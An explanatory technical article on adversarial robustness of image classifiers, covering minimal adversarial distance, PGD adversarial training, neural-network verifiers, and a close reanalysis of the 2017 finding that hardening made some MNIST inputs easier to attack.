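# Inputs that become easier to attack after adversarial hardening, and what they mean for robustness evaluation

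## Background: minimal adversarial distance and how networks are hardened

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples have been documented longest in image classifiers, where the best-known defence is to train the network on altered images until small alterations no longer fool it. After this training, an attacker needs a larger change than before on most images, but a smaller one on some. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, were the first to measure this reduction exactly, and found it in 7 of 35 comparisons on a small digit-recognition network.

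### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier is a function f that assigns an input x one label from a fixed list. For images, x is a list of intensities between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. The network computes a score for each label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. This divides the space of all possible images into regions, each assigned one label. A label's decision boundary is the surface where its score equals the highest score among the other labels.

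Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this surface runs very close to ordinary photographs. They took images that the network AlexNet classified correctly and found a small, hard-to-see change to each that made AlexNet label it "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective because the direction of the change matters. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none.

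*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. Moving the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the network GoogLeNet's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as shown in the copy of the figure in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)). To explain this, the paper considers a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. With 150,528 pixel values, the input size of one standard photograph classifier, and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 1,054 times m.

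### Minimal adversarial distance

How close the boundary lies differs from image to image, so it needs a number per image. Write y for the correct label of x and δ for the change an attacker adds. The minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that produces any wrong label:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is still a valid image.

If the network already misclassifies x, no change is needed and d(x) = 0. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call d(x) the margin in *MMA Training*. Like most authors, they count a tie on the boundary as an error.

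That is the untargeted distance. An attacker may instead want one particular wrong label t (a stop sign read as a speed limit, say), and then the targeted distance applies:

dₜ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) = t and x + δ is still a valid image.

The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted ones, d(x) = min over t ≠ y of dₜ(x). This is because the set of wrongly labelled images is the union of the sets for each wrong label t, and the distance from x to the union is the distance to the nearest of those sets. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

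The distinction matters for regressions because training can shrink the targeted distance to one label while increasing the untargeted distance d(x). Suppose an image of a 7 is at distance 0.05 from the label 1, 0.06 from the label 9 and 0.20 from the label 0, with all other labels further away. If training changes these distances to 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18, an attacker who wants a 0 needs a smaller perturbation than before, even though d(x) has tripled.

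This distance depends on how we measure the size of δ. Four measures are common, and a three-pixel image is enough to show how they differ. Our example uses the change δ = (+0.3, −0.4, 0) and a toy classifier whose score for the correct label is 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.9. The classifier is correct while this score is above zero. The original image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a score of 0.6.

| Measure | Definition | Size of (+0.3, −0.4, 0) | d(x) for the toy classifier |
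|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.4 | 0.12 (all three pixels down by 0.12) |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.2 (pixels down by 0.133, 0.067 and 0.133) |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.3 (first pixel alone, down by 0.3) |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 1 (the same single pixel) |

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the formulas for the first three distances, which apply to flat boundaries. Each divides the score by a different quantity: the sum of the absolute weights (here 5) for L∞, the length of the weight vector (3) for L2, and the largest absolute weight (2) for L1. The three distances therefore stay in fixed proportion from one image to the next when the boundary is flat, but not when it is curved. The paper gives an example of points that all lie at the same L2 distance from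 a parabola but at quite different L1 and L∞ distances. Because a real network's boundary is not flat, a statement about d(x) means little unless it specifies the distance measure.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The result is the undefended network. A hardened network is one that somebody has trained or modified to resist adversarial examples. The most common recipe is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

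min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually every δ whose L∞ size is at most a perturbation budget ε. The inner maximization finds the worst allowed change to each training image, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low despite those changes.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and seven steps of size α = 2. One training step goes as follows. The weights stay fixed at first. The search starts from a random point within the budget around the image and repeats the update

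xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. Each pixel moves by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103 and go to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection changes to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Without the projection, seven steps of 2 could move a pixel 14 units, which is more than the limit of 8.

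The trainer updates the weights only after altering the image. It computes the loss on the altered image with the correct label, takes the gradient with respect to θ, and makes one ordinary descent step. For the next batch of images, it runs a new search against the updated weights.

It isn't obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, since the worst change shifts when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees it for smooth functions and exact inner maxima. Neural networks with the usual activation functions satisfy neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. On MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, their undefended network dropped from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a single gradient-sign step. The hardened network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest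 attack they tried, 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, the hardened network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

The training objective does not include d(x). Training lowers the average loss at a single budget, which does not require the boundary to move away from every image. Ding and colleagues criticise using the same budget for every image, because images differ in how much change they can tolerate.

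### Attacks and verifiers

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it succeeds with a change of size 0.05, the altered image proves that d(x) is at most 0.05. A failed attack doesn't prove that d(x) is larger, since a better attack might succeed. For example, defensive distillation, an early hardening method, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks on every image with better attacks. PGD searches only among changes up to a fixed size, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that works and so estimate d(x) itself. Computing d(x) exactly is NP-hard, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that attacks sometimes overestimate it drastically. Researchers now run many attacks and keep the smallest change found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues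 (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several minimum-norm attacks with random restarts and with runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.

A verifier takes a network, an image x and a distance r, and tries to prove that no image within r of x gets a wrong label. If the proof succeeds, d(x) is greater than r, whatever attacks people invent later. If the property is false, the verifier can return a counterexample, which is an adversarial example. It may also run out of time or fail to decide, which leaves the question open for that r. Carlini, Katz and colleagues repeated the question with larger and smaller r to close in on the minimal distance. In 2017 the method could handle networks of a few hundred units. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that came first in the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, computes bounds on what each layer can output over the whole set of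 allowed changes. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on six image networks whose training was meant to make them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per question, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, and on 14.33% of those for the worst network. The competition's tasks now include a network with 138 million parameters, though size alone is a poor guide to how hard a given proof will be.

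### Robust accuracy

Most published evaluations report neither kind of bound for single images. They report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For n test inputs,

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / n.

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, since inputs the network already gets wrong have d(x) = 0. It falls as ε grows and reaches zero once ε equals the largest d(x) in the set. Plotting it against ε shows the network's whole robustness distribution, which is how its minimal adversarial distances are spread over the inputs. Robust accuracy at a given budget is one point on that curve. In practice, researchers estimate the distances with attacks, so the published value is usually an overestimate.

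RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, fixes the perturbation budget in advance. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that each entry records accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and that the largest CIFAR-10 list has 98 models, all at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The choice of budget can change which network looks better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network had 62% robust accuracy and a network trained with a different defence had 57%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 8% and the other had 27%.

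### Robustness regressions

A robustness regression is an input whose minimal adversarial distance is smaller on the hardened network than on the undefended one:

d(x) on the hardened network < d(x) on the undefended network.

The definition compares two networks on the same input, so no statistic computed for each network separately can determine whether an input meets it. Three invented images illustrate this.

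| Image | d(x), undefended | d(x), hardened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Hardening has tripled the average distance, from 0.04 to 0.12. Robust accuracy is at least as high on the hardened network at every budget, so even the two complete curves do not show that image B has become easier to attack. At a budget of 0.035, both networks score two out of three, but the undefended one fails on A and the hardened one on B. If the values for A and B in the hardened column were swapped, giving A 0.03 and B 0.15, the regression would disappear while the average and the curve stayed unchanged.

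Finding inputs that become easier to attack after hardening requires comparing each input's minimal adversarial distance on both networks, using the same distance measure. Each network needs its own search, because the smallest change that fools one may not fool the other, or may be far larger than the other requires. If the distances come only from attacks, a smaller distance on the hardened network suggests a regression but doesn't prove it, since the attack may have found a larger change than necessary on the undefended network. Proof requires an attack that succeeds on the hardened network at a distance below a verifier's lower bound for the undefended one.

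## The first exact measurement: seven regressions in 35 comparisons

In September 2017 Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill posted an experiment that measured exactly how much harder or easier individual images become to attack after adversarial training. The paper was first titled *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, and some later work still cites it under that title.

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) had already computed exact distances for ensembles of decision trees that told handwritten 2s from 6s. On their hardened ensemble, though, the solver had not finished after a day, so they reported the closest adversarial example it had found within an hour. Carlini and colleagues had exact distances both before and after hardening, at least for some images.

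### Two networks and ten images

The undefended network was an MNIST digit classifier with about 20,000 parameters, tiny even for 2017. Carlini and colleagues trained the hardened network, a version of the same classifier, with the adversarial method of Mądry and colleagues. They picked ten test images arbitrarily. Each image has nine wrong labels, which gives 90 pairs of an image and a target label, such as a 7 to be read as a 1. For each pair, they searched for the targeted distance dₜ(x) on both networks. The main measurements are in L∞, but they also ran the searches in L1.

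Checking one wrong label at a time suits a verifier. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) encodes the question of whether any image within r of x gets a wrong label. On MNIST, this question splits into nine alternatives, one for each wrong label, and each is a list of conditions that must all hold.

### How Reluplex answers one question

The verifier was Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried on 45 networks, each with 300 units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For an image classifier, Reluplex checks whether there is an image in which every pixel is within r of its original value and label t scores at least as high as every other label.

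Nearly everything in that question is linear. The pixel limits are upper and lower bounds on variables, each layer takes weighted sums, and the comparison of scores is nine inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can efficiently decide whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. The nonlinear part is the activation function in each unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A unit with a positive sum is active and outputs the sum unchanged, while a unit with a negative sum is inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix every unit as active or inactive, the question becomes linear, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

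Reluplex avoids most of them by postponing the choice. It gives each unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and doesn't require them to be consistent at first. It then repairs variables one at a time, much as simplex does, wherever a value is out of bounds or a unit's output doesn't match its input. It only occasionally has to split the question into an active case and an inactive case for some unit, and it backtracks if the case it tried leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many units. Even so, some questions take too long to answer in practice.

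A network with one pixel and one unit shows what a proof looks like. Suppose the pixel x is 0.2, the unit computes h = max(0, x − 0.4), the target label scores 2h, and the correct label always scores 0.5. A change of at most 0.3 keeps x between 0 and 0.5. If the unit is inactive, the target scores 0. If it is active, x is between 0.4 and 0.5, so h is at most 0.1 and the target scores at most 0.2. These are the only two cases, and the target scores below 0.5 in both, so the nearest adversarial example is more than 0.3 away. There is one within 0.5, because x = 0.7 gives the target a score of 0.6.

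### The binary search

One answer from Reluplex only places the distance above or below r. To pin it down, Carlini and colleagues repeated the question:

1. Take an adversarial example from an attack and call its distance u. Set the lower end l to 0.
2. Ask Reluplex whether any image within r = (l + u)/2 gets the label t.
3. If there is one, lower u to r. If Reluplex proves there is none, raise l to r.
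4. Go back to step 2 until u and l are within 0.001 of each other.

In the one-pixel network the true distance is 0.45. Suppose the attack finds x = 0.76, at distance 0.56. The answer is no for 0.28 and 0.42, yes for 0.49 and 0.455, and no for 0.4375, so after five questions the distance lies between 0.4375 and 0.455. Ten questions narrow the gap to less than 0.001. Six are enough from a starting distance of 0.05, and eight from 0.2. Larger distances therefore add very few questions. The time the hardest question takes matters more, because the search can't narrow the gap until that question is answered.

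"Exact" thus means to within 0.001. Reluplex also computes in floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs are subject to rounding error.

### The results in L∞

The searches finished for 38 of the 90 pairs on the undefended network and 81 of 90 on the hardened one. Both finished for 35 pairs. The totals fix the rest of the table:

| | Finished on hardened | Unfinished on hardened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
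| Finished on undefended | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Unfinished on undefended | 46 | 6 | 52 |
| Total | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Over the 35 pairs, the mean distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 to about 42 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that adversarial training increases the distance "by an average of 423%", but the correct figure is 323%, since 0.165 is 4.23 times 0.039. The abstract of the revised version correctly gives a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues believed this result was the first proof that any defence had made a network more robust.

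The distance fell for seven of the 35 pairs, by 12.8% on average. These decreases aren't visible in the mean over all 35 pairs. If the seven started at the average distance of 0.039, they ended at about 0.034, and the other 28 must have ended at about 0.198 on average, roughly five times their average starting distance.

Carlini and colleagues concluded from these regressions that a defence can help on one point and hurt on another, so anyone evaluating it has to test many points. They left open which points to test.

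### What a fall for one target says about the image

Each of the seven cases is a pair of an image and a target. An image counts as a regression when its untargeted distance d(x) shrinks, which need not happen when the distance for one target falls.

A pair whose distance falls by exactly the average goes from 0.039 to 0.034. If the nearest wrong label on the undefended network was at 0.036, the image is now easier to fool, so it has regressed whatever happened to the other eight labels. If the nearest label was at 0.030, the image has regressed only if a label other than the target is now closer than 0.030. In general, a 12.8% fall proves a regression when the nearest label's old distance was more than 87.2% of the target's old distance. If the target was itself the nearest label, any fall proves a regression.

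The strict minimum number of regressions among the ten images is therefore zero, though the true number is probably higher. The pairs that finished on the undefended network were probably the closer ones (see below), so a falling pair is more likely to have involved the nearest label or one almost as near. This is an argument about likelihood, and the count of seven can't replace it.

The smallest of an image's nine distances can be compared between the two networks only if all nine searches finished on both. With 35 completed pairs, that is possible for at most three images.

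The seven pairs could have come from as many as seven images or as few as one, since a single image supplies up to nine pairs. Pairs that share an image aren't independent. If training shifts the boundary towards a badly drawn 4, the distances to several labels may well shrink together. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, describe the experiment as covering "90 MNIST samples", which makes it sound much broader than ten images. Treating 7 in 35 as a 20% rate from 35 independent trials also counts pairs as if they were separate images, and the margin of error would be wide even if the trials were independent.

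### The 55 missing pairs

The comparison leaves out 55 of the 90 pairs, and there is no reason to think that they went missing at random.

On a given network, long distances are harder to prove. A larger r leaves more units that could be either active or inactive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much such units matter, using a faster verifier of their own. Two hardened MNIST networks with the same architecture had on average 121 and 546 undecided units at the same budget, and the mean time per image was 3.5 seconds for one and 136 seconds for the other. (This reasoning doesn't carry over from one network to another. The hardened network of the 2017 experiment had much longer distances, and its searches finished more often.)

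If that is what stopped the searches on the undefended network, most of the 35 pairs started close to the boundary and had little room to fall. A pair that started at 0.01 counts as a fall only if its hardened distance is below 0.01, while a pair that started at 0.15, close to the hardened mean of 0.165, counts at any hardened distance below 0.15. In that case, leaving out the pairs that started farther away would make falls look rarer than they were.

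Missing pairs may also bias the result the other way, making falls look more common than they are. This would happen if searches on the hardened network failed where its distances were longest, because most of the pairs lost would then be rises. But only three pairs finished on the undefended network and not on the hardened one. Counting all three as rises gives 7 falls in 38 (18%), and counting all three as falls gives 10 in 38 (26%), so these pairs can't move the share far from 20%.

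The selection more likely hid falls than created them. This assumes that distance made the searches hard, but the cause could have been something else about the network near those images. Without any assumption about the missing pairs, the number of falls among the 90 pairs is between 7 and 62.

Most of that uncertainty was avoidable. For 46 of the missing pairs, the exact distance was known on the hardened network but not on the undefended one. Telling whether the distance fell doesn't require the exact undefended value. Suppose the hardened distance is 0.16 and the attack that starts the search on the undefended network already succeeds at 0.05. The undefended distance is then at most 0.05, so the distance rose. Where the attack doesn't settle the matter, a single Reluplex query can check whether the undefended network has an adversarial example within 0.16. If it has none, the distance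 fell. Reluplex may still have been able to complete that check for a pair where the search got stuck narrowing 0.047 down to 0.046.

### How large the falls are

Each search stops within 0.001 of the true distance, so the difference between two results is also off by less than 0.001. A 12.8% fall from 0.039 is 0.005, five times that limit. Search error could account for a 12.8% fall only if the distance started below about 0.008. The typical fall is therefore real, but the average doesn't show that all seven are. A 2% fall from 0.039, for example, would be 0.0008, which the search can't distinguish from no change.

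The falls are small, however. A fall of 0.005 is little more than one grey level on the 0-to-255 scale, while the mean rise over all 35 pairs is about 32 levels. The attacker's gain on these pairs hardly matters in practice, but the falls contradict the assumption that a defence that quadruples the average distance must help, or at least do no harm, in every case.

Adversarial training may not have caused the seven regressions. Two copies of the same small network, trained in the ordinary way from different random starting weights, will have different boundaries. If neither is more robust overall, about half of the distances will be shorter on the second one. A comparison could therefore show a fall of a few per cent from retraining alone, even if adversarial training had no effect on it. The experiment had only one network of each kind, so it couldn't separate the two causes. The cause doesn't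 matter to an attacker facing these two particular networks, but it does matter for the claim that *hardening* brings the boundary closer. A second undefended network with a different random start would have been the obvious control.

### Exact measurements since 2017

Verifiers soon became fast enough to repeat the experiment on a larger scale. Tjeng and colleagues found minimal distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. For one hardened network with 400 units, they determined whether each image in the MNIST test set could be successfully attacked within a perturbation budget of 0.1. This took about ten hours on eight processors.

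They did not use this speed to look for inputs that had become easier to attack. They write that an increase in the mean minimal distance, or in robust accuracy, "indicates an improvement in robustness", so they report mean distances over 100 samples, and robust accuracy for hardened networks without comparing them to undefended versions. By that standard, the 2017 network had improved.

Marro and Lombardi's data come much closer to answering the question. They computed exact L∞ distances for 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images on three small architectures per dataset. They trained each architecture both in the ordinary way and adversarially, and used the same images throughout. The distances are untargeted, and the solver's absolute tolerance was 0.00001, a hundred times finer than in 2017. But they wanted to know how close attacks come to the true distance, so they compared attacks with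 exact results on each network and did not compare the networks with each other.

Their solver didn't finish everywhere either. From the share of images it solved on each network, one can work out the smallest share that it must have solved on both:

| Architecture | Parameters | Solved, undefended | Solved, hardened | Solved on both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 95.40% | 99.60% | 95.00% |
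| MNIST B | 2,674 | 74.61% | 85.68% | 60.29% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 86.21% | 97.28% | 83.49% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 81.18% | 82.50% | 63.68% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 56.32% | 58.88% | 15.20% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

For MNIST A, both distances are known for more than 2,100 images, compared with at most three in the 2017 experiment. Missing searches could hardly distort a count of regressions for MNIST A. CIFAR-10 C has no missing searches, but its undefended network classifies only 47.85% of the images correctly, which leaves fewer to compare.

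Marro and Lombardi measure the distance to the nearest image that the network labels differently, even when its original label is wrong. An image that the network already misclassifies therefore has a positive distance in their data, which has to be set to zero before the two networks are compared. The hardening was also mild, with a training budget of 0.05 on MNIST against the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, so a count from these networks may not hold for strongly hardened ones. And the dataset has only one ordinarily trained network per architecture, so it lacks the control that was also missing from the 2017 experiment. Marro and Lombardi have published their code, models and data, however, and training a few more networks with 80,000 parameters or fewer takes little compute. Calculating the exact distances takes much more, and the original runs used about 45,000 core-hours.

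## Why adversarial training can move the decision boundary towards an input

The seven decreases in distance that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2017 may have come from retraining alone. But adversarial training can itself move the decision boundary closer to an input, as an example with two inputs shows.

### A trade between two inputs

Suppose a classifier labels a number x as A if it is below a threshold c and as B if it is above. Its two inputs are an A at 0 and a B at 1. With c = 0.3, the minimal adversarial distance is 0.3 for the A and 0.7 for the B. Moving c to 0.5 makes both distances 0.5, which raises the smaller distance but leaves the average unchanged. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 could not fool the classifier on the B before the move, but can after it.

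Adversarial training moves the threshold c this way, while ordinary training barely changes it. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the other's by φ = 50(c − x) for the A and φ = 50(x − c) for the B, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−φ)). At c = 0.3, the average loss on the unaltered inputs is already below a millionth, so ordinary training has little loss left to reduce. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, the attacker moves the A to 0.4, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, and the B to 0.6, raising the average loss to 2.5. Moving the threshold to c = 0.5 lowers this loss to 0.007, the minimum for any threshold.

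Some losses of this kind are unavoidable. If two correctly classified images with different labels are a distance D apart in L∞, L2 or L1, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. If it first changes at distance s from one image, the other image has a wrongly labelled point about D − s away. Their minimal adversarial distances therefore add up to at most D. Raising one of them to r must reduce the other if the other was previously more than D − r. In the threshold example, D is 1 and the B's distance started at 0.7, so raising the A's distance above 0.3 had to reduce the B's.

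Photographs rarely come close to this limit. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that most distances to the decision boundary were below 4/255 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Increasing one such image's distance to 8/255 forces another's to shrink only if the two images differ by less than 12/255 in every pixel, which would make them near-duplicates with different labels.

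Other losses happen because the classifier isn't flexible enough. Suppose the classifier uses the same threshold for daytime and night-time photographs, and the attacker can't turn day into night. The daytime inputs are an A at 0 and a B at 1, and the night-time inputs are an A at 0.4 and a B at 1.4.

| Threshold | A, day | B, day | A, night | B, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
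| 0.7 for both | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 by day, 0.9 by night | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving the shared threshold to 0.7 makes the smallest distance to it as large as possible, 0.3, but the daytime B loses 0.2 of its distance. With separate thresholds for day and night, the daytime B loses no distance. The night-time B still does, because its distance and the night-time A's always add up to 1.

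A large network can bend its boundary differently around different images, so in principle it could avoid most losses of the daytime kind. However, adversarially trained boundaries seem to bend less. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training reduces the boundary's curvature as well as increasing its distance from the images. The training objective also doesn't favor a boundary that spares every image over one that moves closer to some images but has the same average loss.

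### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues worked out how fast the boundary approaches or leaves a given image at any moment of training. Let φ(x, θ) be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so that φ is positive where the network is right and zero on the boundary. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image x. Treat training as continuous, with the weights θ changing at the rate θ′. The speed of the boundary relative to x is the rate at which the distance from x to x̂ grows:

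s(x) = [ ∇θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′ ] / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)‖_q.

The numerator is the rate at which the correct label's score rises relative to its rival's at the point x̂ as the weights change. The boundary near x̂ moves away from x if this rate is positive and towards x if it is negative.

The denominator is how steeply φ changes with the pixels at x̂. Dividing by it converts a gain in score into a distance, so the same gain moves the boundary farther where φ is flatter. The subscript q depends on how we measure distance (1 for L∞ and 2 for L2), and the gradient replaces the weights in the Background section's formulas for a flat boundary.

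The formula follows from two facts. The moving point x̂ stays on the boundary, where φ is zero, so the change in φ due to the weights and the change due to the movement of x̂ must cancel:

∇ₓφ · x̂′ + ∇θφ · θ′ = 0.

And because x̂ is the *nearest* boundary point, moving it directly away from x lowers φ as fast as possible, by ‖∇ₓφ‖_q per unit of distance. The boundary therefore has to retreat by exactly the gain in φ divided by that steepness. (L∞ needs a separate argument, which Xu and colleagues provide, because it isn't differentiable everywhere.)

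In the threshold example, φ has a steepness of 50 in x. If c rises at 0.2 per unit of time, A's lead at the threshold grows at 50 × 0.2 = 10, so the speed is 10/50 = 0.2. For B, the same movement of c gives a speed of −0.2.

For a real training step, θ′ is minus the average gradient of the loss over a batch of n altered images. Substituting this into the formula turns the numerator for image i into an average of n terms:

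−∇θ φ(x̂ᵢ) · ∇θ L(xⱼ + δⱼ), for j = 1 to n.

Only the term with j = i comes from the altered copy of image i. The other n − 1 terms come from the rest of the batch, since all the images share the same weights. The boundary moves towards image i whenever the sum is negative, even if the image's own term is positive. This happens to the B at c = 0.3. Its altered copy at 0.6 is still well on the correct side and contributes almost nothing, while the A's altered copy pushes the threshold up.

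The formula describes one piece of the boundary moving smoothly. A new misclassified region can also appear closer to the image than x̂ is, and the distance then drops suddenly, even if the speed was not negative beforehand. Xu and colleagues note that the nearest point can jump in this way, and that the piece of boundary being followed can disappear.

### One training step on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues computed these speeds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from two partly trained versions. The first had only ordinary training and classified 85% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. The second had some adversarial training and classified 75% of unaltered images correctly, and 42% under a 20-step PGD attack. They ran a single step of adversarial training on each version, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and calculated the speed for the correctly classified images in the batch.

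Among the images less than 8/255 from the boundary, the speed was negative for 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second, even though these images were in the batch that the step was training on. Xu and colleagues call this pattern "conflicting dynamics", because the boundary moves away from some vulnerable images and towards others in the same step.

They also followed adversarial training from scratch. They left out the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) because too few images were correctly classified. After that, the share of vulnerable images with negative speeds declined over training but never reached zero.

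This is good evidence that training moves the boundary towards some images while moving it away from others, but it doesn't show how many images end up closer to the boundary on the finished network. Suppose the boundary moves towards each image in 30% of steps and away from it in 70%, always by the same distance. Every image then ends up farther from the boundary, by an average of 0.4 of that distance per step. But if the boundary moves towards the *same* 30% of images at every step, those images all end up closer to it. The share of images with negative speed in one batch could be the same in both cases, and so could a curve of that share over training. To distinguish the two cases, Xu and colleagues would have had to follow individual images to the end of training and compare their final distances from the boundary with those on an undefended network.

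The size of the losses is also unknown, because the speeds come from a derivative and the published plot rescales them so that the largest is 1. A negative speed may mean a loss of a thousandth of a grey level or a whole grey level.

The nearest boundary points, found by running the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack for 100 iterations, are also approximate. For L∞, the attack found points that passed the checks for about 85% of correctly classified images, and the boundary speeds exclude the rest. A point that passes is close to a *local* minimum of the distance, so another part of the boundary may be nearer to the image and moving in the opposite direction.

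The experiment didn't include a step of ordinary training from the same two networks, so we can't say whether 29% is more or less than an ordinary step would produce. Ordinary training also moves the boundary towards images. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the distance to the boundary for 1,000 randomly chosen images after every epoch on FASHION-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Under ordinary training, the average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even late in training when the error rate was already low. When they replaced half of each batch with PGD images, the average stayed much higher and declined only slightly.

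Mickisch and colleagues also found that the boundary moved closer to misclassified images under both kinds of training. The loss function penalises mistakes, which pulls the boundary towards these images, and the network classifies them correctly once the boundary has passed them. A correctly classified image that lies between the boundary and a misclassified image may end up closer to the boundary as it moves, but they report only averages and histograms, which don't track individual images.

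### What a fixed budget guarantees

An image's own term in the batch average can also fail to move the boundary away from it. The boundary's speed depends on what happens at x̂, which is on the boundary, but adversarial training lowers the loss at the altered image x + δ, which may be well beyond the boundary or well short of it. Ding and colleagues proved the consequences of this for a single image.

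Let ℓ(δ) be the highest wrong score minus the correct score at x + δ. It is negative where the network is right and reaches zero at the minimal adversarial distance d. Suppose a training step lowers the worst value of ℓ within the budget ε, and call the old worst value ρ. The proof looks at the smallest change that brings ℓ up to ρ, and shows that this change can't get smaller. What that implies for d depends on how ε compares with the old d:

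- If ε = d, then ρ is zero and the smallest change that reaches it is d itself. The distance can't fall.
- If ε is below d, then ρ is at most zero. The network reaches that level before the boundary, so the training step raises a *lower* bound on d.
- If ε is above d, then ρ is at least zero. The network reaches that level only at or beyond the boundary, so the step raises an *upper* bound on d.

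An upper bound can rise while the quantity beneath it falls. Take an image at a distance of 2 grey levels and a budget of 8, and let the loss grow in a straight line with the size of the change. Two different updates each reduce the loss at the edge of the budget from 3 to 2:

| | Loss with no change | Distance d, where the loss is 0 | Loss at 8 levels | Upper bound, where the loss is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
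| Before the update | −1.0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Update 1 | −1.2 | 3 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Update 2 | −0.29 | 1 | 2 | 11.5 |

Adversarial training rates the two updates as equally good because it measures them by the loss at 8 levels. Update 2 halves the distance to the decision boundary even though it raises the upper bound more than update 1 does. The guarantee becomes useful only once the worst loss within the budget falls below zero, because then no change of up to 8 levels fools the network.

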